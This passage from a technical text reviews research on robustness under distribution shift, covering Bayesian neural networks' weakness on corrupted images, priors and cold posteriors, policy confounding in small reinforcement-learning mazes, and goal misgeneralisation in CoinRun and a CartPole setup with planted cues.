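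Bayesian averaging had a reputation for coping well with unfamiliar inputs. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why this classifier did not. On normal test images, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP setting. On heavily pixelated images that a person could still recognise, it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the MAP setting.

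They found the same weakness in smaller networks. The table gives accuracies for one of them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The mean-field method approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, which takes less compute.

| Test images | MAP setting | Average by HMC | Average by mean-field method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| With Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
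| Rescaled | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Striped | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| Brightened | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |

The networks in these experiments only classify images. They take no actions, so their mistakes do not affect the data they receive later.

### Weights that the training data never test

The pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training example, which means their value is always zero. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A weight on an always-black pixel therefore contributes nothing, whatever its value, and the likelihood of the training data does not depend on it. If the prior treats that weight w as independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives

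p(w, other weights | data) = p(w) · p(other weights | data).

The posterior for w is the same as its prior, however many images the network trains on. The MAP estimate of w is zero, because the Gaussian prior is highest there. In each network in the Bayesian average, w is a random draw from the prior.

The weights on a pixel that is always black don't affect the prediction until the pixel changes. Suppose that 100 such inputs all rise to 0.5 and that their weights are independent with a variance of 1. Each input then adds a variance of 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to a neuron's input, so together they add a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5. The MAP weights on these inputs are zero, so the MAP prediction does not change.

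Izmailov and colleagues used a smaller weight variance of 0.01 on MNIST, but one of their tests added pixel noise with a standard deviation of 3. With these values, 100 unused inputs would still add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each neuron.

In a linear model, this noise cancels in the average prediction, since the random weights are as often negative as positive. Izmailov and colleagues show that the average prediction of a Bayesian linear regression equals that of the MAP setting, and only the predictive uncertainty grows. The noise does not cancel in neural networks, because they pass each sum through a nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative values with zero. If the input to a neuron that should output zero has noise with a standard deviation of 5, the neuron will output about 2 on average, because only the positive errors remain. The next layer receives these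 inflated values from every neuron. When the corruption is very large, the class that each sampled network predicts depends on its random weights and no longer on the image.

Always-black pixels are the simplest case of a problem that arises whenever a weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. For example, if two pixels are always equal in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior. The MAP setting makes the two weights equal, so its output does not change if one pixel brightens and the other darkens by the same amount. The Bayesian average does change.

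Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, have this problem with regularities inside small patches. Shifting an image hardly changes which patches it contains, and the Bayesian networks performed well on shifted images. Random noise produces patches unlike any in the training data and harmed their performance far more. In a more direct test, Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the 50 directions in which MNIST images vary least. The MAP setting was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. Both were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

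The mechanism can also lower accuracy without deliberate corruption if the training set is tiny, because a few images leave many directions untested. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network was 53.4% accurate and the MAP setting 66.4%. With 1,000, the two were nearly equal at about 90%.

Unlike the seller in the last section, the network has a good setting among its candidates, since the MAP setting works on the corrupted images. The problem is closer to a wrong prior. If 100 weights each have a prior variance of 1, the probability that all of them lie within 0.1 of zero is about 10⁻¹¹⁰, so the prior almost rules out networks that ignore the unused inputs. As with the dogmatic prior, the data never correct it.

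### Priors that follow the data

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior called EmpCov, which reduces the variance of first-layer weights in directions where the training images do not vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights of each first-layer neuron have a Gaussian prior with covariance

αΣ + εI,

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction with no variation in the training inputs, the prior variance is only ε. With ε = 0.0001, the 100 inputs above would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 5.

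For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with fog and added brightness, which shift the average pixel value. If every pixel rises by c, a filter's output changes by c times the sum of its weights. A second prior that keeps this sum close to zero gave much better results on both corruptions. Each prior therefore helps with a particular kind of change, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that neither fully solves the problem.

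Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, corrected the inputs and left the prior unchanged. Their method, ShiftMatch, adjusts the signals at each layer so that their means and spatial correlations match those from training. At the highest level of corruption on CIFAR-10, it improved the accuracy of Bayesian networks by 24.6 points and that of deep ensembles by 12.4. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. ShiftMatch made the Bayesian network more accurate than a plain deep ensemble, but it needs a batch of corrupted test images to measure their statistics, which an agent that must act on the first unusual image does not have.

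In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) use a prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, which makes the network less certain about inputs far from the training data. For training, they draw many small samples from the original data, and these samples differ from one another roughly as shifted data might. They report much better uncertainty estimates under shift, which is a different aim from keeping the predictions correct.

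### A spurious correlation is a different problem

Izmailov and colleagues also tested a spurious correlation. They altered the MNIST training images so that ten pixels revealed the correct digit, then tested the networks on images without this cue.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MAP setting | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Bayesian average, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
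| Bayesian average, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

Here the Bayesian average with the ordinary Gaussian prior was more accurate than the MAP setting in both networks. The misleading pixels were active in training and went dark afterwards, so the unused-input mechanism does not apply. The likelihood depended on the weights attached to those pixels and was higher for networks that relied on the cue.

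For the same reason, EmpCov did not help. The ten pixels varied a lot in training, so this prior allowed large weights on them. It is based on the assumption that variation in the inputs signals useful information, but a spurious cue can vary as much as a real one. The Bayesian average also lost a lot of accuracy, so averaging over the posterior at best partly protects against spurious correlations.

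### Why cheaper approximations can be more robust

Many Bayesian methods that use less compute do well on shifted data, which seems to contradict these results. Izmailov and colleagues explain that such methods often stay close to the MAP setting. For example, a deep ensemble averages several approximate MAP settings, all of which have small weights on unused inputs.

The mean-field method avoids part of the problem because it cannot represent the true posterior. When two pixels are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights precisely but do not constrain the difference. The mean-field method treats the two weights as independent, so their sum and difference have the same variance. Keeping the sum precise therefore makes the difference precise too. This does not help with an always-black pixel, because the method's distribution for that pixel's weight can match the prior exactly.

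*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. Its learned sampling method agreed with HMC on 94.6% of CIFAR-10 predictions, more than a deep ensemble did. At the highest level of corruption, accuracy was 57.3% for HMC, 63.9% for the learned sampler and 71.4% for the deep ensemble, so the method closer to HMC also lost more accuracy.

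*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compared nine computationally light methods on a natural shift. The researchers trained networks to recognise sleep stages in recordings from mice, then tested them on recordings from other laboratories, a different genotype and another species. For one of their two networks, the best method raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 76.0 to 82.5 on the shifted recordings and from 89.7 to 91.9 on familiar ones. Methods that combined several separately trained networks generally did best. The researchers did not test HMC, so their results support the practical methods but do not show that the exact posterior would be as robust.

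### Cold posteriors

If the exact posterior includes too many poor networks, one remedy is to make it artificially narrow. Researchers do this with a temperature T:

p_T(w | data) ∝ [p(data | w) · p(w)]^(1/T).

At T = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences in probability between settings. If one setting is twice as probable as another at T = 1, it is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as probable at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the MAP setting.

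Cooling also narrows the distribution of unused weights, because it multiplies the variance of a Gaussian by T. At T = 0.01, the 100 unused inputs would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 5. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, this temperature improved accuracy under some kinds of noise but reduced it under some other corruptions, with little improvement overall.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that cooling the posterior (T < 1) improves predictions even when the inputs have not changed. This cold posterior effect is puzzling because T = 1 should be best on average if the prior and likelihood are correct.

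One explanation, from Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, is that the cold posterior effect comes largely from data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, such as mirror images. These copies are not independent observations, so the usual likelihood is wrong for them. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) also concludes that the effect nearly disappears without augmentation. But *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) used a proper likelihood for augmented images and still found the effect.

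*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) suggests that common priors assume far more labelling errors than standard image collections contain. A colder posterior gives the labels more weight, which suits these collections. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with data curation alone, with augmentation alone and with a poor prior alone. They therefore doubt that it has a single cause or a simple fix.

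The approximation to the posterior also matters. Cheng and colleagues tested seven practical approximation methods using four families of priors on three image datasets, without augmentation. The effect was strong for mean-field methods and weak for methods that use a group of separate networks. Replacing the Gaussian prior with another simple one made little difference. So the effect can occur without augmentation, at least when the approximation is crude.

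### Bayesian deep Q-learning

The same effect occurs in agents that learn by acting. Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict Q(s, a), the total discounted reward after taking action a in situation s. The agent does not know the true total, so it compares its prediction with a target built from the reward r it has just received and its own prediction for the next situation s′. The temporal difference error is

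δ = Q(s, a) − [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where γ is the discount per step and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Suppose the network predicts 6, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the best action in the next situation has a predicted value of 4. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the error is 1.4.

A Bayesian version needs a likelihood for these errors, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. An error of size δ then reduces the log-likelihood by δ²/(2σ²), where σ is the assumed standard deviation. Minimising squared errors, as ordinary Q-learning does, therefore maximises this likelihood.

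In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) built such an agent with a Gaussian prior over its weights. It approximates the posterior with ten parallel samplers and explores by Thompson sampling, following one sampled network for several steps at a time.

They tested the agent on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, at temperatures from 0 to 1. They ran each setting 50 times with different random seeds. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in Breakout, for which they had tuned the agent's other settings at T = 1.

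A cold posterior understates the agent's uncertainty, so Thompson sampling should explore less and may miss better actions. Van der Vaart and colleagues therefore also used Deep Sea, where an agent must explore persistently to find the reward. Over 40 seeds, a group of MAP networks again did better than the full posterior. These networks can still disagree because different random starting points can lead to different solutions, and this disagreement presumably preserves some exploration.

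### Heavier tails and learned priors

To check the prior, van der Vaart and colleagues trained ordinary Q-learning agents in 18 environments and examined the weights of a hidden layer. Large weights were more common than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted much better. A weight more than five standard deviations from zero has a probability of about one in 1,200 under a Laplace distribution and one in 1.7 million under a Gaussian with the same variance.

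*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) had found a similar pattern in image classifiers. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) adds the theoretical point that even if all the weights are Gaussian, a network's outputs become more heavy-tailed as it gets deeper. However, the weights of trained networks also reflect the training procedure, so they suggest a prior worth testing but do not establish that it is the right one.

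Van der Vaart and colleagues tested two replacements for the Gaussian prior on MinAtar, with 30 seeds each. At T = 1, a Laplace prior improved performance significantly, although they had tuned the agent for the Gaussian. A learned prior did better still. They made it by fitting a flexible distribution with 11 parameters to the weights of each layer, using agents trained in environments other than MinAtar. In Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix, the learned prior almost closed the gap between the full posterior and the MAP agent. Neither prior had much effect on the MAP agent.

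These gains seem to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the choice among simple priors hardly matters. The inference method may be one reason. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavier-tailed priors helped image classifiers when they sampled from the posterior, as van der Vaart's agent does, but made little difference with a mean-field method. The tasks also differ, and nobody has yet compared all these methods on the same agents.

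The experiments measure performance within each benchmark, not under distribution shift. The learned prior carried over to new games, but each agent then trained on the game it was scored on. A heavier-tailed prior would not fix the problem with unused inputs either. A hundred unused inputs, each with value 0.5, still add noise with a standard deviation of 5 if the prior's variance is also 1. Izmailov and colleagues tried two priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t, and neither removed the weakness on corrupted images.

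### Temporal difference errors are not Gaussian

The Gaussian likelihood did not fit either. Van der Vaart and colleagues collected 8,192 temporal difference errors from trained agents in each of 19 environments and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test rejected the Gaussian in every environment, even after they matched its mean and variance to the data. With this many errors, the test rejects at a gap of about one percentage point, so it does not show a serious misfit on its own. The shapes of the error distributions differed greatly between environments, which is stronger evidence of a misfit.

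This is to be expected, because an agent with a fixed policy has no random errors in a deterministic game. Predictions for successive situations also share most of their future rewards, so their difference need not be Gaussian even if each prediction is.

Van der Vaart and colleagues gave the agent a likelihood fitted to the errors of an agent that had already mastered the same game, which is information a new agent would not have. When they combined this likelihood with the learned prior and ran 10 seeds, the agent learned nothing in Asterix. In the other three games, the full posterior now beat the MAP setting, but both did worse than they had with the learned prior and the Gaussian likelihood.

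The likelihood also determines how strongly each error changes the weights, which may explain the poor results. A trained agent makes mostly small errors, so a likelihood fitted to them has a sharp peak. A new agent makes much larger errors, which can produce very large and unstable changes to the weights. Van der Vaart and colleagues conclude that a better likelihood would have to be realistic and easy to optimise. In their experiment, the cold posterior effect disappeared only because the MAP agent lost more performance than the Bayesian one.

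## A maze agent that stops using the signal

The image classifiers failed on pictures unlike their training data. An agent can also fail in a familiar environment, because its policy determines which parts of that environment it sees. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this in a small maze, where agents learn to use a signal they need and later stop using it. The agents are ordinary neural networks without an explicit prior.

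### The maze and the ice

The Frozen T-Maze has a start on the left and two goals at the right-hand end, one green and one purple. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. Reaching the goal of the same colour gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and every step carries a penalty of 0.1. After the start, the agent sees only its location, but its input includes its last ten observations, so it can remember the signal.

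An agent that wanders at random needs the signal until the end, but one that has settled on two shortest paths can stop using it earlier. Suppose the agent always moves up first when the signal is green and down first when it is purple, then heads right. If it is on the upper path, the signal must have been green, so it can pick the right goal from its location alone. The maze has other shortest paths, however, and an agent whose two paths shared a cell would still need the signal there.

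Suau and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy using data the policy has just produced. During training, they regularly tested the agents in the original maze and in a copy with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice moves agents on the upper path to the lower one, and vice versa. The results are averages over ten trials.

In the icy maze, the average return rose early in training and then fell as the agents committed to their preferred paths, while in the original maze it stayed high. The paper plots the drop but doesn't state its size. Reaching the wrong goal instead of the right one lowers the return by 2, but the agents probably didn't reach the wrong goal every time. An agent that always did would average below −1, and the plot in *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement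 Learning* (Suau, 2024), a thesis that includes the same experiment, goes down only to −0.6.

The ice changes the rules of the maze, but the agents could already have produced the same effect in the original maze by moving down twice from the upper path or up twice from the lower one. Suau and colleagues use the term out-of-trajectory generalisation for the ability to act well on paths that the environment always allowed but the agent's policy rarely or never takes. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee through a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies. A wet floor would be a different kind of test, because the robot has never driven on one.

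A further test supports their explanation. They gave the network the same observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the colour swapped, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting action probabilities. Before training, swapping the colour made almost no difference in any cell. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference in the top right cell, close to the goals. That difference had shrunk by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the difference at the starting position had grown. The agents had therefore learned to remember the signal and then lost the ability.

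### Sufficient under one policy, insufficient in the maze

In the theory behind the experiment, the state is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a representation keeps only some of those variables. A representation is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the next reward and the next representation for every state and action. In the T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the initial signal and the current location.

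A representation is π-Markov if it meets the same condition for the states the policy π visits and the actions π takes. Under the two-path policy, location alone is π-Markov from the first step onwards. The requirement can be very weak. For example, an agent that never leaves the start always gets the same reward, so it can predict everything it will experience without keeping any variables.

Suau and colleagues say that a policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state s and action a,

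R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the probabilities of the next representation differ in the same way. The left side is the reward that goes with a value of Φ(s) while the agent follows π. On the right, "do" means that someone sets Φ(s) to that value and considers every state compatible with it, including those that π never visits. If Φ is the agent's location, the reward at the green goal is +1 on the left, but on the right it is +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

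This is policy confounding, because the policy links the agent's location to the signal and therefore to which goal gives the reward. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a π-Markov representation needs only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, the policy has confounded it. The agent creates this correlation itself, whereas other spurious correlations are already present in the training tasks.

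A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. If an agent always starts in the same cell and takes the same steps, it can infer its location from the elapsed time and use that time to choose its actions. Suau and colleagues interpret several earlier findings this way. Agents can score well in deterministic Atari games by memorising sequences of actions, and some agents base their choices on a game's timer or on clouds in the background. This suggests that policy confounding also occurs outside toy mazes, but Suau and colleagues leave open how common it is in realistic settings.

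### Two hypotheses with the same likelihood

The following Bayesian agent is an illustration that does not come from the paper. It considers two hypotheses about the goals. Under "signal and location matter", the goal that matches the signal pays +1 and the other −1. Under "location is enough", the goal at the end of the agent's current path pays +1 and the other −1. One of these hypotheses is true, whereas the pricing agent's models were all wrong. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when the agent follows its path to the end.

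| Signal | Path | Goal reached | Signal and location matter | Location is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Upper | Green | +1 | +1 |
| Purple | Lower | Purple | +1 | +1 |
| Green | Lower | Purple | −1 | +1 |
| Purple | Upper | Green | −1 | +1 |

The two-path policy produces only the first two rows. These data are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the agent's odds never move from their prior value, as with the red handles and long springs.

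A preference for simplicity then leads the agent to favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the rule that uses the signal takes three more bits to describe than the rule that uses only location. With a prior that halves for each extra bit, the agent favours "location is enough" by eight to one throughout. If the signal is green and ice pushes the agent onto the lower path, the agent values the purple goal at 8/9 − 1/9 ≈ 0.78 and the green goal at −0.78. It goes to purple and gets −1. The prior is not extreme, since it gives the true hypothesis a probability of one in nine.

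Exploration early in training would have settled which hypothesis was true. Suppose both hypotheses allow for a misread reward in 5% of episodes. An episode from the last two rows of the table is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable under the true hypothesis. Two such episodes change the odds from 8:1 for "location is enough" to about 45:1 against it. Later episodes on the usual paths cannot undo this. The agent does not have to store the old episodes, because the posterior preserves their effect.

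PPO has no such memory. In the 2023 experiments it collected 128 steps at a time, or roughly 16 episodes, trained on them three times and then discarded them. The network's weights still carry traces of earlier batches, but once the agent takes only two paths, new data no longer penalise changes that weaken its use of the signal. Suau and colleagues suggest that the agent may forget that the signal was once important.

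### A corridor and a diversion

The same pattern appeared in two other small environments. In Key2Door, the agent has to pick up a key at the left end of a corridor and open a door at the right end. Its observations do not show whether it has the key. In training it always starts on the left, so by the third cell it always has the key and can choose its actions from its location alone. In the test it starts in the second-to-last cell without the key.

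In Diversion, the agent sees both its row and its column in a grid with two rows. The best path stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore which row it is in. In the test, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row. Memory plays no part in this failure, because the agent's current observation includes the row.

In both environments, PPO's return in the test version rose at first and then fell, as in the T-Maze.

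### Keeping old data and adding noise

Suau and colleagues also tested DQN, the standard form of deep Q-learning. DQN is off-policy, meaning it can learn from data produced by earlier policies, and it trains on samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer. It still performed optimally in the original and test versions of all three environments long after it had settled on a policy. They explain that its returns were slightly lower in the tests only because the shortest path is longer there and every step carries a penalty.

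DQN's performance depended on the size of its buffer. DQN began with random actions and reduced their share to zero over the first 20,000 steps. A buffer of 100,000 steps could hold an entire T-Maze run, including this exploratory phase. With a buffer of 10,000, the last exploratory data are gone by step 30,000, and DQN's performance on the ice declined as PPO's had. The text gives these sizes, but the legend of the plot in Suau's thesis gives 20,000 and 200. If the legend is right, even the larger buffer lost the exploratory data by step 40,000, and DQN's success with it is harder to explain.

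Another remedy is to keep the data varied. In the T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer coped with the ice if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. PPO coped if random actions replaced 20% of its choices during training. The same measures helped in Diversion, but neither solved the problem in Key2Door.

The reason is probably how far an agent must stray to produce an informative episode. In the T-Maze, two wrong moves are enough. If a random action is equally likely to be any of four moves, 20% noise produces two downward moves in a row about once in 400 attempts. A later version of Key2Door has two actions, left and right, and the agent starts beside the key. With 20% noise, a trained agent moves the wrong way 10% of the time. To reach the last cell without the key, it has to drift four cells to the right while trying to go left, which happens in about one episode in 7,000 with 20%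 noise and about one in 140,000 with 10% noise.

More noise would produce more of these episodes, but it can be dangerous outside a simulator and can change which policy is best. For example, if noise often makes an agent stumble, the shortest path along the edge of a cliff is no longer a good choice.

### Exploring before each episode

A more deliberate way to vary the data is to let the agent explore at the start of each training episode and then follow its own policy from there. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) calls this method Explore-Go. It works with PPO as well as with off-policy methods, because the agent still learns from what its current policy does after the exploration phase. In the T-Maze, this exploration could leave the agent on either path with either signal, which would break the link between location and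 colour.

Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate the method with a cross-shaped grid in which the agent must reach the centre. Each of four training versions has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. An agent that always takes the best path sees each colour with only one correct action, so it can choose its action by colour. Explore-Go also places the agent on the other arms under the same colour. PPO with Explore-Go did significantly better than plain PPO on a white background, which neither agent had seen. This is a harder test than the ice, because no path in the training versions leads to a white background.

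Varied data can also contain errors. In a grid with four connected rooms, adding random moves to DQN's buffer helped DQN slightly in unfamiliar layouts but increased the average error in its value estimates. DQN computes its targets from its own value estimates, which are unreliable in places it rarely visits. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that these wrong estimates can create spurious correlations. DQN with Explore-Go had a low error and did much better in new layouts.

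The exploration phase uses steps from which the main agent may learn nothing. An earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go* (2024), tested it on Procgen, a set of computer games with randomly generated levels. The method improved performance on new levels in some games but not in others.

### How the advantage function helps

The equal-likelihood argument explains why on-policy data do not keep the network using the signal, but not why the network stops using it. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) attributes this partly to how an agent scores its actions.

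Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust the probability of each action the agent took in proportion to a score. The score can be the action's Q-value, or expected total reward. In that case, an action with a high Q-value gets a strong push upwards every time the agent takes it, even if its probability is already close to 1. The alternative is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)),

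where V(Φ(s)) is the average value of all the states that share the representation Φ(s), weighted by how often the policy visits them. Researchers mainly use the advantage because it makes the updates less noisy. Suau proves that it also equals

(1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the probability of that state and action given the representation, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other states and actions that share the representation. The more common a combination is, the smaller the first factor.

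Suau calculated the effect for the later version of Key2Door, in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The table is for an agent that ignores that information and represents only its location. It shows the scores for moving right in the last cell before the door, which is correct only if the agent has the key.

| Probability of the best action | Chance of lacking the key there | Q-value with key | Advantage with key | Q-value without key | Advantage without key |
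|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | below 0.1% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

If the agent takes the best action with probability 0.9, a thousand moves to the right with the key have a total score of 1,000 using Q-values and about 6 using advantages. The network uses many of the same weights whether or not the agent has the key, so repeated updates towards moving right with the key can also make the agent more likely to move right without it. Using advantages keeps these updates small, while a rare mistake without the key still gets a score close to −1.

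The choice would not matter with unlimited data, because subtracting V(Φ(s)) does not change the average update. The difference arises because a small batch may contain visits to the last cell with the key but none without it.

In all three environments, PPO agents trained on Q-values did poorly when forced off their usual paths, while agents trained on advantages did well. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, gave similar results. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

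This seems to contradict the original experiment, in which PPO used advantages and still failed. Suau points out that most versions of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a batch contains only visits to the last cell with the key, under the policy in the bottom row of the table. Nine in ten moves are to the right, with an advantage of 0.006, and the rest are to the left, with an advantage of −0.044. Normalising turns these into about 0.33 and −3, so the small updates to the policy become large again. When Suau compared PPO with and without this step in Key2Door, the agents that normalised failed the test. Turning off normalisation, which is a default setting, may therefore be enough to fix the problem.

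The T-Maze results suggest that training on advantages also helps by keeping the agents' paths varied. Agents trained on Q-values ended up with one fixed path for each colour, while those trained on advantages kept using several paths and responded to the signal throughout the maze. Their location never fully revealed the colour, so their data continued to show that the signal mattered. The experiment does not separate this effect from the change in scores.

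Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, because all three environments tested were built to expose policy confounding, and notes that the advantage does not guarantee a representation based on true causes. The proof also assumes that the agent estimates Q-values at least partly from complete episodes. Q-values estimated by a network that ignores the key would contain the same error. The advantage only changes the weight of events that occur. In the bottom row of the table, the agent almost never reaches the last cell without the key, so the large negative score for moving right there has almost no effect on training.

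## Cues planted in training: a coin's position and a tool tag

The maze agents created their misleading correlation themselves, by settling on two paths that tied location to colour. A correlation can also be present in the training tasks from the start. In the experiments below, researchers planted a correlation in the training tasks, trained an agent on them and then broke the correlation. The agents are all neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and none has an explicit prior or posterior.

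### A coin that was always on the right

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, worth 10, for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

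The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it had a goal other than the one its reward specified. They consider it more dangerous than incompetence because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but on every training level, going right earned the same amount as getting the coin.

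In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment on 50,000 test levels with moved coins, and the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A script that picked at random among three rightward moves did almost as well, at 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the remaining 3.63 points come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

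The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. But PPO also trains a critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, and the critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The two parts of the network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same data.

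### Moving some of the coins

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels (2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. A commenter on an earlier account of the same experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read the chart as showing a drop to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of levels with a randomly placed coin rose.

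In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level after training with coins only in the rightmost 20%. A similar change worked less well in a maze where Langosco and colleagues had always put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

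The share of informative levels an agent needs varies. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three small mazes and varied the share of levels in which the shortcut fails from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on random levels needed a share of about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had not tested shares between zero and 2%, so their result left open how small the share could be.

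Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training may not remove a shortcut that fails in only a small share of levels. Suppose total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and the shortcut fails in a share α of the training levels. Following the shortcut then lowers average reward by at most α. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the shortcut. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels and training gets within 2% of the optimum, the agent may still learn to go to the corner instead of looking for the cheese. A Bayesian agent that considers both rules would need only a few clear counterexamples to reject the shortcut, as in the T-Maze.

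The proposed remedy is to train the agent more on levels where it does badly. The training program keeps a store of levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and replays those with the highest regret. Regret is high when the mouse runs to an empty corner, so the program replays that level often. In theory, an agent that gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the same levels, including mixtures in which the shortcut nearly always fails.

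In practice, this usually lowered the share needed. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of the levels were informative, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version, which also edited levels and computed the best achievable reward exactly, worked well at every nonzero share tested. But the best achievable reward can rarely be computed exactly. In a maze with keys and chests, a version that used the agent's own best past result instead did worse than ordinary training. The agent had seldom done well in the informative levels, so its estimated shortfall there was small.

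### Eight extra inputs on a pole

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, planted a more direct cue. In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and it scores one point per step, up to 500. Four inputs describe the physics: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The researchers added eight inputs that indicated the best action during training and turned into pure noise in the test. They compared an ordinary PPO agent, which received all twelve inputs, with one that received only the four real ones.

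| Pole | All inputs, training | All inputs, test | Real inputs only, training | Real inputs only, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Twice as long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Three times as heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The ordinary agent lost at least 95% of its score each time. The CoinRun agent could still move right when the coin was elsewhere, but this agent kept using noise in every decision, and the pole fell almost at once.

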